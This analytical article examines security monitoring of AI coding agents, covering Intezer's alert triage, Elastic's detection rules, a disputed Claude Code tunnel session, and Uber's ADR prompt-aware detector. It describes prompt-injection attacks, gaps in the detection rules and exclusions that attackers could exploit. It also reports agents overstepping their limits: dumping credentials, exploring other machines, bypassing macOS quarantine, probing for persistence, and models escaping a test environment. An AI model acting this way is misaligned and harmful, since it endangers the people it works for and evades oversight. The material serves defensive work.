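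The Hacker News (2026) reports that Intezer's verdicts were 98% accurate on an earlier set of 25 million alerts. At that rate, about 1,460 of the 73,000 verdicts would be wrong, roughly a hundred times the number of real attacks. Overall accuracy is a weak measure when attacks are so rare. If attacks were the only alerts that needed action, a program that closed every alert would be right about 99.98% of the time and still miss all 15 attacks. The share of real attacks that triage dismisses would be a far more useful measure, but Intezer doesn't publish it.

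Research on other systems shows that this share can vary widely. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of using a language model for triage on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. Each method dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. One recurring error was to treat an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless, when the model may have searched the wrong machine or time window. With a method that searches step by step, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records.

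These tests used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, but the system's design also mattered a lot. Tsegai and colleagues built an alternative in which one part proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides. The system can close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or its investigation was sufficiently complete. With the same model, this design missed only 3.1% of attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods.

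Amazon's security team reports a similarly good result for its own triage agent. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) found that the agent recognised 97.1% of real incidents, compared with their estimate of 85% to 90% for human analysts, and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. It dismissed only 47.8% of false alarms about malicious files running on a machine. Begimher and colleagues attribute this to limited records from inside the machine, the kind of records that alerts about an agent's child processes depend on.

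Intezer's finding that nearly all of these alerts are false is fairly safe from errors of this kind. If its sorting had missed 40% of the attacks, the true number would be about 25 instead of 15, still only 0.03% of the alerts. The finding that no agent carried out an attack is much easier to overturn, because one misjudged alert would be enough. A hijacked agent is also easy to misjudge, since its process tree can match a harmless one's.

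Sorting alerts cannot uncover an attack that raised none. The fake weather skill for OpenClaw, which did its work within one process, could easily be such a case. A closed alert also doesn't prove that a machine is clean. Schonberg (2026), in *Alert fatigue is costing you*, reports that 1.6% of the machines in Intezer's live forensic scans were still compromised after the endpoint product had marked the threat as dealt with. Schonberg works in Intezer's product marketing, and the article promotes its service, but the result is still a useful warning.

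Alerts on harmless agent activity can also appear on a machine that is under attack. Sophos saw mostly one or the other, but Huntress's *Codex Red* describes a case with both. In March 2026, a developer on a Linux machine complained to Codex that the fans were loud. Codex suggested slowing the processor, which silenced the fans but left the cause, a hidden cryptocurrency miner, running. A few hours later, the developer installed Huntress's endpoint software, which raised alerts on the attackers' commands and on Codex's. One of Codex's commands used curl to check a web app on the same machine, and Huntress notes that an intruder looking for local services might do the same.

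At least two groups of attackers were active on that machine, stealing credentials as well as mining. The analysts had to read Codex's session logs to separate its commands from the attackers'. They could have safely closed the individual alerts explained by those logs, but lowering the whole machine's priority because its owner was using Codex would have hidden a serious intrusion.

Changes to detection rules last longer than decisions about single alerts. Intezer's main advice is to tune the old detections that fire on routine agent work, and teams usually do this by adding exclusions. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many companies use. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in place after three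 years, probably because people review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops it from firing. A company's private rules may fare better, but they face the same problem.

Many exclusions are also easy to exploit. Dhananjeyan and U calculate that an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of those based on file paths just by choosing a suitable file name. An exclusion for any program called `codex.exe` would have this weakness. Adding the full path gives limited protection in Intezer's example, because Codex is installed in the user's AppData folder, where any program running under that account can normally write. An exclusion that also requires OpenAI's signature and the specific harmless command is much harder to abuse, and an expiry date would force someone to review it.

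## Elastic's investigation of a Claude Code session on a Mac

Intezer judged alerts one at a time, but several of its cases depended on facts that no single alert contained. In *Living off the coding agent*, published in August 2026, Elastic reconstructed four days of activity on one Mac. On the last day, shells running under Claude Code logged in to a web application at a temporary public address, opened a tunnel from the internet to the laptop and installed jobs that kept the tunnel running. Elastic doesn't decide whether this was a developer running a dashboard or an intruder keeping access, because the records fit both.

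Some of the alerts came from Elastic Defend, the company's endpoint sensor, which raises alerts itself when, for example, it detects a malicious file. The others came from rules that search the stored telemetry every few minutes.

### Recording every child process

Elastic's rule *GenAI or MCP Server Child Process Execution* creates a record when an AI tool starts another program. It checks only whether the parent process is on a list of known tools, so ordinary work triggers it constantly. It records a `git status` command as well as one that reads a password.

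Analysts couldn't work through such a list, so Elastic treats these records as building-block alerts, which provide context for other alerts. Elastic's *About building block rules* explains that building-block alerts stay off the alerts page unless an analyst changes a filter. But another rule can search them and raise a visible alert when it finds a pattern.

### Tracing an alert back to an AI tool

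The OpenClaw rules check only a process's direct parent. In February, Elastic (2026) introduced *Elastic Defend Alerts from GenAI Utility or Descendant*, a rule that searches the whole ancestry using the same method as Elastic's rule for package installers.

The query first collects the unique process identifiers of AI tools that have recently started a child process. It then takes each alert from the sensor and checks whether any of those identifiers appears in the alerted process's list of ancestors. With short invented identifiers, this could look as follows:

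```
claude            41
└─ zsh            57
   └─ python3     63
      └─ curl     78    alert; ancestors 63, 57, 41
```

The query collected process 41 because it is named `claude` and started a shell. Process 41 is also an ancestor of `curl`, three levels up, so the query attributes the `curl` alert to Claude Code.

Builds, package installs and approved scripts are the usual harmless causes of these alerts. Elastic's first version returned every alert it could trace to an AI tool, except those from a few excluded rules. The current version groups the alerts by machine and AI tool, and reports a group only if it contains at least two different detections. A build that only sets off the same detection fifty times is no longer reported.

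Each run covers only nine minutes of data, so the query never combines two detections half an hour apart. It can also miss an alert deep in the process tree if the AI tool has not started a direct child within those nine minutes. It identifies most tools by process name alone, so it misses any that run as `node`, such as Gemini CLI. OpenClaw is the exception, because the query searches the command line for its name.

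The query also excludes nine detections, including *Persistence via GenAI Tool*, the rule that later detected the LaunchAgent on this Mac. Elastic doesn't explain why, but these detections may fire so often on processes descended from AI tools that the threshold of two would be too easy to reach.

### Access to sensitive files

Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) checks the names of files and of the processes that open, create or change them. It fires when an AI tool accesses saved browser logins, cookies, the macOS keychain, a cloud `credentials` file or a shell start-up file. This covers the reads that Claude Code makes with its built-in tool, which do not appear in process records. On Linux, however, the rule receives only file-creation events, so an agent can read an existing credential file without triggering it.

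The rule has other gaps on every system. Its description mentions SSH keys, but the only SSH file in the query is `known_hosts`, which lists servers the user has connected to. The query omits the usual names of private keys and `.env` files. The rule also doesn't match when Claude Code starts a shell that runs `cat` on a credentials file, because the process that opens the file is then `cat`.

Elastic expects security scanners and code-analysis work to cause some false alarms, but most of the noise came from one file, `Local State`. Programs built on the Chromium browser engine, including Claude's desktop app, keep settings in this file, which can also hold the key to a browser's cookies. In a March 2026 change note, Elastic expected an exception for the file to remove 74% of the rule's noise. An earlier version of the rule exempted only Claude's own copy on Windows. The current version exempts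 any program's copy in certain Windows application folders, but still covers Chrome's copy, which is stored elsewhere. In the same note, Elastic attributed 99% of the OpenClaw rule's noise to the two network commands excluded from that rule.

### Domains not seen before

Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025) applies only to Macs. The rule fires when an AI tool contacts a domain that does not appear in the previous seven days of such connections or on a list of allowed domains. A newly installed MCP server, a package registry, or a change in a vendor's infrastructure can trigger it.

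The first version allowed about 70 domains or patterns, and by September 2026 the list had more than 100. Some entries are very broad. Anyone can publish a site under `github.io` or rent storage under `amazonaws.com`, so an agent could send stolen data to either without triggering an alert. The entry for the monitoring company Datadog has also lost a dot and now reads `*datadoghq.com`, which exempts any unrelated domain ending in those letters.

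Like the file rule, this one checks which process performs the action. If Claude Code starts a shell and the shell starts `curl`, the connection belongs to `curl` and the rule doesn't match. The logins in the July session went through `curl`, so a more general rule had to catch them.

That rule is Elastic's *Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain* (2025). It also flags new connections, but from any process and only to domains with endings that attackers favour. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain*, a version for AI tools, lists endings such as `.xyz`, `.shop`, `.online` and `.life`. Many small businesses also use these endings, so a first visit to a harmless shop's website can trigger an alert.

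### Programs that start at login

macOS has a process called launchd that starts and supervises other programs. A LaunchAgent is a settings file that tells launchd to run something when the user logs in, and it can also tell launchd to repeat the job at intervals or restart it when it stops. Elastic's *Persistence via Suspicious Launch Agent or Launch Daemon* calls this a standard macOS mechanism, and many ordinary applications rely on it. The rule itself therefore looks for new settings files with suspicious contents, such as program locations that malware commonly uses.

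Elastic lists a separate rule, *Persistence via GenAI Tool*, among the sensor's own behaviour rules. It covers persistence that an AI tool sets up, so the process ancestry matters even if the settings file looks legitimate. A user who asks an agent to start a local server at every login could presumably trigger the rule.

### 20 to 22 July: VPN software, a script and a memory file

The Mac had been producing alerts for three days before the session that Elastic investigated. On 20 July, Elastic Defend classed two VPN programs, `pritunl-client` and later `wireguard-go`, as malicious files.

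On 21 July, a shell ran the Python script `/tmp/mcp_clean_landers.py`, which connected to an analytics service and triggered the *Suspicious Python Script Execution and Network Connection* alert. Elastic judged from the form of the requests that the script was retrieving data rather than sending it out. "Landers" is advertising slang for landing pages, which fits the `spend` and `ads` figures that appeared two days later.

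The same day, `cat` wrote to `MEMORY.md`, where Claude Code keeps notes on a project for later sessions. An attacker could plant instructions there that Claude Code would read each time it worked on the project. But Claude Code may have updated its own notes with a shell command such as `cat > MEMORY.md`, as Elastic also suggests.

Elastic's rule *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* covers that folder. It fires when a process changes an AI tool's files and hasn't done so recently. Software updates cause false alarms, and so does git when it downloads a project with a `.claude` folder. Elastic doesn't list this rule among those that fired on the Mac.

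The number of building-block records then rose sharply on 22 July. Elastic gives no count, and a busy day of coding would also cause a sharp rise.

Elastic gives some weight to the order of events, in which tunnel software came first, then more child processes, then the logins and LaunchAgents. The early events are weak evidence. A VPN client usually connects a laptop to a private network, often an employer's, whereas a reverse tunnel lets outsiders reach the laptop. An investigator who looks back three days from a suspicious session would also find odd alerts on many developers' machines.

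### 23 July: a login, a tunnel and a watchdog

On 23 July, Claude Code was running with `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions`. Judging by its name, this flag makes bypass mode available but may not switch it on, so the flag alone doesn't show how many of the later commands a person approved.

A shell running under Claude Code used `curl` to repeatedly request the `/login` page of an `lhr.life` address until the server answered normally. It then posted a user name and password, requested a summary and extracted a figure called `spend`. The domain belongs to localhost.run, a free service that gives a program on someone's computer a temporary public address. The shell sent a similar login to a `trycloudflare.com` address, Cloudflare's equivalent, and extracted `spend` and `ads`. The shell's status messages included the Russian word for "check".

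The password was exposed mainly on the Mac and in the telemetry, where it appeared in the command line. Elastic describes it as posted in plaintext, but the addresses began with `https`, so the connection was encrypted at least as far as the tunnel provider.

The session also started `cloudflared`, Cloudflare's program for opening a reverse tunnel to a service on the laptop. The sensor recorded contact with `api.trycloudflare.com` but not the program's arguments, so the port and the service behind it are unknown. Elastic Defend raised a malicious-file alert on a copy of ngrok in the project folder.

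The last stage was a set of LaunchAgents with matching names ending in `server`, `ngrok`, `lhr`, `tunnel` and `watchdog`. The session used PlistBuddy, a macOS tool for editing settings files, to make the watchdog run every 60 seconds, and `launchctl` to load it. Another `curl` command checked that the login page was still reachable at its public address. The session also ran `pgrep`, probably to see whether the related programs were running.

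Roughly, the records form two separate trees:

```
claude                            agent runtime
└─ zsh                            shells
   ├─ curl                        logs in at the tunnel addresses
   ├─ cloudflared                 publishes a local service
   ├─ PlistBuddy, launchctl       configure and load the watchdog
   └─ pgrep                       looks for related programs

launchd                           starts programs for macOS
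└─ ngrok                          another tunnel program
```

In the earliest ngrok alert, the parent process was zsh, but later activity appeared under launchd. A program started by launchd doesn't have Claude Code among its ancestors, so the ancestry query can't attribute that program's alerts to Claude Code. To connect the two process trees, an analyst has to find which process wrote the LaunchAgent file and which program the file specifies.

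### Which rule caught which step

| Date | Step | Alert | What set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | VPN programs appear | malicious file | the classification of the programs |
| 21 July | Script contacts an analytics service | Suspicious Python Script Execution and Network Connection | a Python script that makes a connection |
| 21 July | `cat` writes to Claude Code's memory | none named | |
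| 22 July | More child processes | GenAI or MCP Server Child Process Execution | the parent process |
| 23 July | Login at a tunnel address | Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain | probably the ending `.life` |
| 23 July | `cloudflared` publishes a service | Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Web Service | contact with Cloudflare's tunnel service |
| 23 July | ngrok appears | malicious file | the classification of the program |
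| 23 July | LaunchAgents keep the tunnel alive | Persistence via GenAI Tool | persistence beneath an AI tool |
| 23 July | `pgrep` looks for processes | Process Discovery via Built-In Applications | the use of a discovery tool |

No rule covered the whole sequence, and none of the named rules was triggered by the password itself. One rule flagged the login to `lhr.life` because the domain ends in `.life`. That rule would not have fired if the only login had gone to the `trycloudflare.com` address.

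In its current form, the ancestry query would probably not have joined these alerts either. It counts only the sensor's own alerts, which leaves out the network rules, and it also excludes the persistence rule. Of the alerts named for 23 July, only the ngrok one would count, and the query needs two.

Elastic's analysts found the Mac through two other leads. A descendant process of the agent had contacted a domain that VirusTotal rated poorly, and a group of endpoint alerts included one from the persistence rule. Both leads pointed to the same session, but the analysts had to reconstruct the rest of it themselves.

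### A developer administering a dashboard

Nearly every step on 23 July would make sense if someone had built a dashboard for advertising costs, was running it on a laptop and asked Claude Code to put it online so they could open it from elsewhere. Claude Code would then have started a tunnel, waited for the login page to respond, logged in and requested a small summary to confirm that the dashboard worked. It would have added a watchdog because free tunnels tend to drop and come back at a new address.

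The details support this quite well. During its login checks, the shell discarded the page contents, which a thief would normally keep. The LaunchAgents had related, descriptive names, and one was for the dashboard's server. Someone who tries one free tunnel after another could easily end up with three. The Russian status message may mean only that the user writes to Claude Code in Russian.

### An intruder keeping access

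An intruder who controlled Claude Code, through prompt injection or the developer's account, would have a trusted parent process for every command. Free tunnels would also suit an intruder, because traffic goes to a well-known provider and the address is easy to replace. If a defender blocked one of the three tunnel services, the intruder could use another, and the watchdog would detect a failed connection within about a minute. The repeated requests to `/login` would then be checks that the intruder still had access.

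Advertising accounts are also worth stealing because they can hold budgets and payment details. The unexplained write to `MEMORY.md` could have carried instructions into later sessions. Descriptive names are weak evidence against this explanation, since an intruder can choose them too.

Coding agents do run malware. The security company Field Effect responded to an incident on 23 April 2026 in which a Cursor session running Claude Code executed heavily disguised AppleScript, Apple's scripting language. Field Effect identified the program as Atomic Stealer, password-stealing malware that also spread through OpenClaw skills, and believes the attacker had tricked the person operating the agent. The code was enough to establish that the activity was malicious, whereas Elastic describes no disguised code or known password-stealing malware in the July session.

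### Evidence that would decide between them

The published process records can't settle the matter, but several other sources might.

| Evidence | If a developer did it | If an intruder did it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the Claude Code session | a request to publish the dashboard | no such request, or instructions from outside content |
| Age and owner of the application | the user's own project, with earlier work on it | unfamiliar, or new that week |
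| Addresses in the login commands | the same as those of the laptop's own tunnels | an address that belongs to another machine |
| Visitors in the dashboard's access log | the user's phone, home or colleagues | unknown addresses |
| Text added to `MEMORY.md` | notes about the project | instructions to restore access or hide activity |

A LaunchAgent whose name ends in `lhr` suggests that the laptop ran its own localhost.run tunnel, but Elastic doesn't show that the `curl` command used that tunnel's address. Comparing the two addresses is probably the quickest technical check. If they match, Claude Code was logging in to a service on the same laptop; if not, it was using a password on somebody else's service.

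Prompts would help most, if the company was already collecting them. According to Elastic, Claude Code can export the user's prompts, the results of tool calls, and whether each call was approved automatically or by a person. In August 2026, Elastic described how it records every tool call, shell command and file read in Cursor. A matching prompt wouldn't prove that the developer typed it, because an intruder with access to the account could have. Someone would have to ask the developer, preferably by phone, because an intruder may also control the laptop's chat and email.

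The published evidence makes it more likely that the developer was responsible than an attacker, because the actions form one coherent task and Intezer's figures suggest that attacks are very rare among alerts of this kind. But even if the developer meant no harm, an internal dashboard is still on the public internet, perhaps protected only by a password. Elastic therefore treats the case as high severity without calling it confirmed malware, which seems right.

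### A keychain read that is normal

The building-block rule also recorded this command on the same Mac:

```
security find-generic-password -a <user> -w -s "Claude Code-credentials"
```

`security` is Apple's command-line tool for the keychain, the `-s` option selects an entry by name, and `-w` prints the stored secret. Here the secret is the token that logs Claude Code in to Anthropic's service. According to Elastic, it is documented behaviour for Claude Code to fetch its own login this way. An analyst who didn't know the product would see an AI agent extracting a login token from the keychain, which a password thief would also do.

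This command reads only the `Claude Code-credentials` entry, which belongs to its parent process, Claude Code, whereas Intezer's agent exported the whole keychain to obtain one token. The same command would warrant immediate investigation if it named a browser or a cloud service instead. An exception should therefore specify the full command and the Claude Code parent.

Even the narrow exception isn't completely safe, because a malicious script in the session could run the same command and send the token elsewhere. Claude Code needs to send the token to Anthropic, so a connection to an unfamiliar server right after the read would warrant investigation.

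Product knowledge also speeds up the rest of the investigation. An analyst who recognises `lhr.life` as a tunnel service can immediately check what the laptop was publishing, instead of spending time on why the domain has a poor reputation. Elastic advises identifying the type of service before relying on its reputation or domain ending.

### Three shorter cases

Elastic also describes three incidents on other machines, without dates or final verdicts.

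In the session Elastic investigated, Claude Code was the effective parent of Apple-signed copies of Python and `osascript`, the macOS program that runs AppleScript and JavaScript. These processes wrote JavaScript files to `/tmp` and ran them repeatedly. Both programs are living-off-the-land tools, but an agent could plausibly do the same while automating a Mac application, so the contents of the files would matter far more than the process names.

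In another case, a Cursor session tried to export decrypted keychain entries and filter them for logins to MCP servers and Linear, a project-management service. Elastic's endpoint controls blocked the export. The filter suggests that the agent was trying to repair one connection, but the block was justified whatever the purpose, because the command would have decrypted far more than the logins needed for that repair.

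In the remaining and most worrying case, Claude Code, running with a permission bypass, downloaded an unsigned program over unencrypted HTTP. It tried to remove the mark that macOS puts on downloaded files and to give the program a makeshift signature. It also probed `.zshenv`, a file that zsh loads whenever it starts, apparently to test whether it could gain persistence there. Developers sometimes remove the mark or re-sign a program to run their own builds, but together with the unencrypted download and the probe, these steps closely resemble the ClawHavoc installation.

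### Raising priority when secrets, tunnels or persistence follow

The July session suggests that analysts should open a case when a process beneath the agent reads or sends a secret, publishes a local service or arranges to start again after logout. They can then use the building-block records to see what led up to it. The count of child processes is a background record of when the agent was active and what it started. A spike in that count shouldn't open a case, because the count rises when someone gives the agent a large task.

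Elastic gives similar advice in its analysis of an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they stole credentials and moved between servers. Elastic recommends exceptions for noisy routine activity, such as package installs on build machines, but would keep alerts on credentials, unusual destinations and persistence, even for processes running under an approved agent. Elastic matched its rules to public accounts of the intrusion, so its recommendation is based on reasoning rather than measured detection rates.

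A company could turn this order of work into a rule over its stored alerts. The rule would group alerts by machine and agent session, ignore the number of child processes, and raise the priority when two different kinds of outcome appeared within a day. The tunnel and the LaunchAgents would have raised the priority on 23 July. The ancestry query's nine-minute window is too short for this rule, because a person working with an agent can easily take an hour between steps. A longer window will join more unrelated events, so the rule should also look for a shared project folder, address or program name.

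One harmless task can produce two outcomes, so seeing them together is weaker evidence of an attack than it may appear. Someone publishing a dashboard, for example, needs a login, a tunnel and a way to keep both running. The combination is still a good reason to investigate soon, because outsiders may be able to reach the machine.

If an analyst only kills `cloudflared`, the watchdog may restart it within a minute. The analyst should therefore remove the LaunchAgents first, then the tunnels, and then replace the password that appeared in the command line. Before removing the files, the analyst should copy them along with `MEMORY.md` and the session's records, since they may be the only evidence of who wanted the tunnel.

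## Uber's system that reads prompts as well as actions

The user's prompts might have settled Elastic's case, but the published alerts didn't include them. Uber routinely collects the prompts its employees give to agents. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that does this, Agentic AI Detection and Response, which had been running for over ten months when they wrote. They argue that process records show what an agent did but not what someone asked it to do, which makes harmful actions hard to tell from harmless ones. A mismatch between the request and the actions is often the best evidence that something is wrong.

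In Uber's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work. The agent reads SSH keys and makes a web request, though a summary requires neither. If the user had instead asked why a login to a server was failing, the agent might have had good reason to look at the SSH folder and open a connection. The endpoint records of the two sessions could look much the same.

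| Step | Session record | Endpoint record |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for a summary | the full request | nothing |
| Agent fetches the ticket | the tool call and the ticket's text | a connection to Jira |
| Agent reads an SSH key | the tool call and the file's path | a file read, if the sensor records reads |
| Agent makes a web request | the tool call, the address and the data | a connection to the address |

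The session record can also show what caused the agent's actions, because it includes the text the agent fetched and any instructions hidden in it. Uber tested this by re-enacting AgentFlayer, an attack published by the security company Zenity. In this attack, a malicious email automatically creates a Jira ticket, and Cursor follows the ticket's hidden instructions to read local files and send out credentials. ADR flagged the injection, the credential access and the outgoing data.

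### From a session file to an alert

Coding agents save their conversations on the user's machine. Claude Code writes text files under `~/.claude/projects/`, Cursor uses a database called `state.vscdb`, and Cline keeps a file for each task, according to *ADR Sensor*, Uber's page for the open-source version of its collector. The collector reads these records once an hour and converts them to a common format. Each run takes 0.182 seconds on average, so it puts little load on the laptop.

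The sensor extracts the user's prompts, the agent's stated reasoning, and the tool calls with their arguments and results from each session. It also lists the machine's MCP servers and installed Python and JavaScript packages, which show what the agent could have used.

Li and colleagues considered a gateway that intercepts traffic between the agent, its model and its MCP servers. They preferred local files because a gateway requires changes to the agent software, doesn't work with streamed responses and misses the machine's configuration. AgentSight instead captures prompts from encrypted traffic on the machine.

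A fast model then screens every event. It checks for phrases typical of prompt injection, requests that touch credentials or permissions, and risky combinations of steps that would be harmless alone. It closes only events that look clearly benign and passes on the rest. In the ticket example, the SSH key should be enough for the model to pass the session on. The published tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, for this step.

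A slower model, Claude Sonnet 4 in the tests, investigates what remains. It can look up three kinds of information and chooses which it needs:

- the source code of the tool that the agent called, which shows whether a supposed Jira tool also reads files
- a library of known attack techniques, with advice on detecting each
- company policy, which may forbid an action that no attacker was behind

Sessions that still look suspicious go to human analysts.

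Before deployment, a separate system called the Explorer searches for attacks that the detector finds difficult. One agent invents variants of known attacks, another runs them in a sandbox, and a third adds the most useful ones to the library. The Explorer scores each variant as follows:

score = progress × naturalness × damage^1.2

Progress measures how far the attack got, naturalness how harmless it looked, and damage how much harm it could do. The score multiplies the three, so a blatant attack ranks low even if it would be very destructive. The exponent gives damage slightly more weight, so doubling damage multiplies the score by about 2.3, while doubling either of the others doubles it. The best variants are kept and used to generate new ones.

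### Results on 302 tasks

Li and colleagues also built a test set, ADR-Bench, with 42 malicious and 260 harmless tasks. The tasks use 133 MCP servers and average 28.5 tool calls each, so the detector has to find the harmful step in a fairly long session. Some tasks come from earlier benchmarks or published incidents, and GPT-4 generated some of the harmless ones. Li and colleagues compared their detector with three others and also used a second benchmark, AgentDojo, which tests for prompt injection.

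| Detector | ADR-Bench attacks caught (of 42) | False alarms (of 260) | AgentDojo attacks caught (of 38) | False alarms (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

ALRPHFS compares an agent's behaviour with a store of known attack patterns, GuardAgent checks it against written security policies, and LlamaFirewall is a set of guardrails from Meta. ADR caught 67% of the attacks in ADR-Bench with no false alarms. Because the benchmark has only 42 attacks, ADR's true detection rate on such tasks could plausibly be between about 52% and 79%.

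ADR also had an advantage on its own benchmark. The 17 techniques behind the malicious tasks come from the same threat framework as the detector's library, so the slower model had advice on the kinds of attack it would face. It could also read the tools' source code. Without the code, it caught 24 attacks and, judging by the published scores, raised five false alarms. That is still clearly better than the other three, but ADR's lead is much smaller on AgentDojo, which Uber didn't design.

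The misses were unevenly distributed:

| Kind of attack | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access and running malicious actions | 13 | 6 |
| Abusing permissions | 1 | 4 |
| Bypassing security controls | 5 | 0 |
| Corrupting data or the agent's reasoning | 5 | 4 |
| Disrupting operations | 4 | 0 |

Permission abuse covers tools with more access than they need and agents that impersonate others. These attacks are probably hard to detect because the agent may be allowed to make every call. Corrupted data poses a similar problem, since an agent that accurately summarises a falsified report does what its user asked. The groups are small, however, and one more detection would have doubled the rate for permission abuse.

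The fast screen accounts for some of the misses. When Li and colleagues removed it and sent everything to the slower model, detection rose from 67% to about 80%, so the screen had probably dismissed five or six real attacks. The cost rose from $0.024 to $0.031 per task, or from $240 to $310 a day for 10,000 sessions of similar length, which is a small price for the extra detections. But the slower model alone also raised two false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks, which would mean about 77 a day at the same rate. Saving analysts' time is therefore a better reason to keep the screen than saving money on the model.

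### What no false alarms in 260 tasks can show

A detector can pass 260 harmless tasks without an error and still have a false-alarm rate above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarm is (1 − *p*)^260. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^260 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/260) = about 0.0115, or 1.15%

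Uber's system was processing over 10,000 sessions a day from more than 7,200 machines when Li and colleagues wrote the paper. If 1.15% of those sessions raised false alarms, there would be about 115 false alarms a day. Hu (2026), in conference slides also titled *ADR*, gives a newer figure of over 200,000 sessions a day. The same rate would then produce about 2,300 false alarms a day.

This limit applies only to sessions that resemble the benchmark's harmless tasks. On AgentDojo, ADR wrongly flagged 3 of 55 harmless cases (5.5%), so the false-positive rate depends heavily on the cases tested.

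In production, analysts labelled 49% of the alerts they reviewed as false and 34% as true. The other 17% were correct, but the activity was not malicious, mostly because Uber's own security testers had been imitating attackers. A prompt may show that someone wants to break into a server but not whether the company has authorised them to try, so Li and colleagues suggest taking the user's job into account.

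Many of the false alarms came from long sessions on large codebases. Li and colleagues say these were often cautious referrals of complicated but harmless work, which analysts then cleared, rather than errors as the benchmark defines them. The distinction is fair, but each referral still takes up an analyst's time. They don't publish the number of alerts, so the false-alarm rate per session is unknown. Intezer's much higher share of noise isn't comparable, because Uber counted only the alerts left after two rounds of automated checks.

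### Leaked credentials, and few real injections

The most common true alerts concerned exposed credentials. ADR found hundreds of serious cases, in 26 categories, of employees or their agents accidentally sending passwords, keys or tokens outside the company's network. According to Hu, the recipients included AI vendors and MCP servers, and many of the credentials were long-lived.

A search for text that looks like a key can find some of these leaks without comparing the agent's actions with the request. For example, if a developer pastes a key into a prompt and asks the agent to use it, the agent's actions match the request, but the search can still find the key.

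Hu describes prompt injection as "surprisingly rare in production" and recommends no action on it for now. Poisoned packages and overly curious skills were becoming more common. Reading session records at Uber uncovered careless handling of secrets, but Uber's experience therefore provides little evidence about how well ADR detects hijacked agents. That evidence comes from the benchmarks and staged attacks such as AgentFlayer.

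### When the request is the wrong yardstick

A mismatch between the user's request and the agent's actions shows that the agent went beyond its task, but not that an attacker made it do so. Hu gives the example of an agent that couldn't log in because a certificate had expired. It should have asked the user to log in again. Instead it dumped credentials, set off EDR alerts, found SSH keys and began exploring other development machines. The process tree would look much like an intrusion, and the session record would show as large a mismatch as a successful prompt injection. An analyst has to read the steps between the request and the first suspicious action to find the certificate error that would explain the behaviour.

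Vague requests cause the opposite problem, because few actions would clearly fall outside them. "Fix the build" could justify installing packages, changing settings and reading a token.

The prompt can also come from the attacker. In an exercise at Uber, the attacker added a custom shell tool to an assistant, then told the assistant to download a script and pass it to Python, supposedly to test a sandbox. The command matched the prompt, but ADR still raised an alert because both were suspicious. In the Nx attack, the malware supplied the prompt, so the agents' search for sensitive files also matched it.

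For such cases, *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes writing a profile of what each agent is for, based on company policy, the agent's role and its configuration, and judging the agent's behaviour against it. A travel-planning agent that starts exporting customer records would violate its profile even if a user had asked for the export.

They tested four monitors on about 10,500 finished AgentDojo runs. An injection had succeeded in 2,480 of them. The score below is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen successful attack as more suspicious than one of the other runs, also chosen at random, so guessing would give 50%.

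| What the monitor uses as its standard | Score | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| No stated standard | 84.3% | 65.3% |
| The agent's raw configuration | 89.7% | 68.4% |
| The user's request (AlignmentCheck) | 90.9% | 95.9% |
| The profile | 94.9% | 75.9% |

The profile gave the best ranking overall. But at the fixed alert threshold used for the last column, the monitor that relied on the user's request raised alerts that were correct far more often, and it caught nearly as many attacks (91.2% against 93.3%). This supports Uber's approach when the user is trustworthy, as AgentDojo assumes. Nearly a quarter of these runs were successful attacks, so alerts from all four monitors would be correct much less often in a company where attacks are rare.

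A profile is also harder to write for a coding agent than for a travel planner, because developers use coding agents for almost anything. ADR's policy lookup partly serves the same purpose as a profile, although removing the lookup made almost no difference on ADR-Bench.

### An hour's delay, and blocking in time

Since the sensor runs hourly, a theft can be up to an hour old before ADR begins to examine it. The script in the Nx attack took far less time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that leaked credentials had often left the company before anyone saw the alert. Analysts also had more of these alerts than they could review by hand.

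Uber's system blocks the simplest credential leaks by scanning each prompt before it reaches the agent. It does this with a hook, a small program that the agent runtime starts at set points and that can inspect, change or stop what the agent is about to do. Cursor and Claude Code both support hooks. Uber's hook looks for known key formats and for strings random enough to be a password or token.

The hook flagged 212 different strings, of which 206 were real credentials and 6 were false alarms, so 97.2% of the flagged strings were real. A news report on the release, *It’s 11 PM; do you know what your agents are up to?*, presents this figure as the share of secrets that Uber blocked. That share can't be calculated without knowing how many secrets the hook missed, which Li and colleagues don't report. By their description, the hook checks prompts, so it may not stop a key that the agent reads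 from a file later in the session.

Each hook runs as a separate child process under the agent. A security team that deploys hooks should record their paths and command lines as expected automation, or the hooks will add to the noise.

Li and colleagues say that such simple checks fail when the detector has to understand what a tool does or why the agent is using it. The ticket example is one such case. ADR's slower path took an average of 29.7 seconds per task, which is fine for an investigation but would be a long wait before every command.

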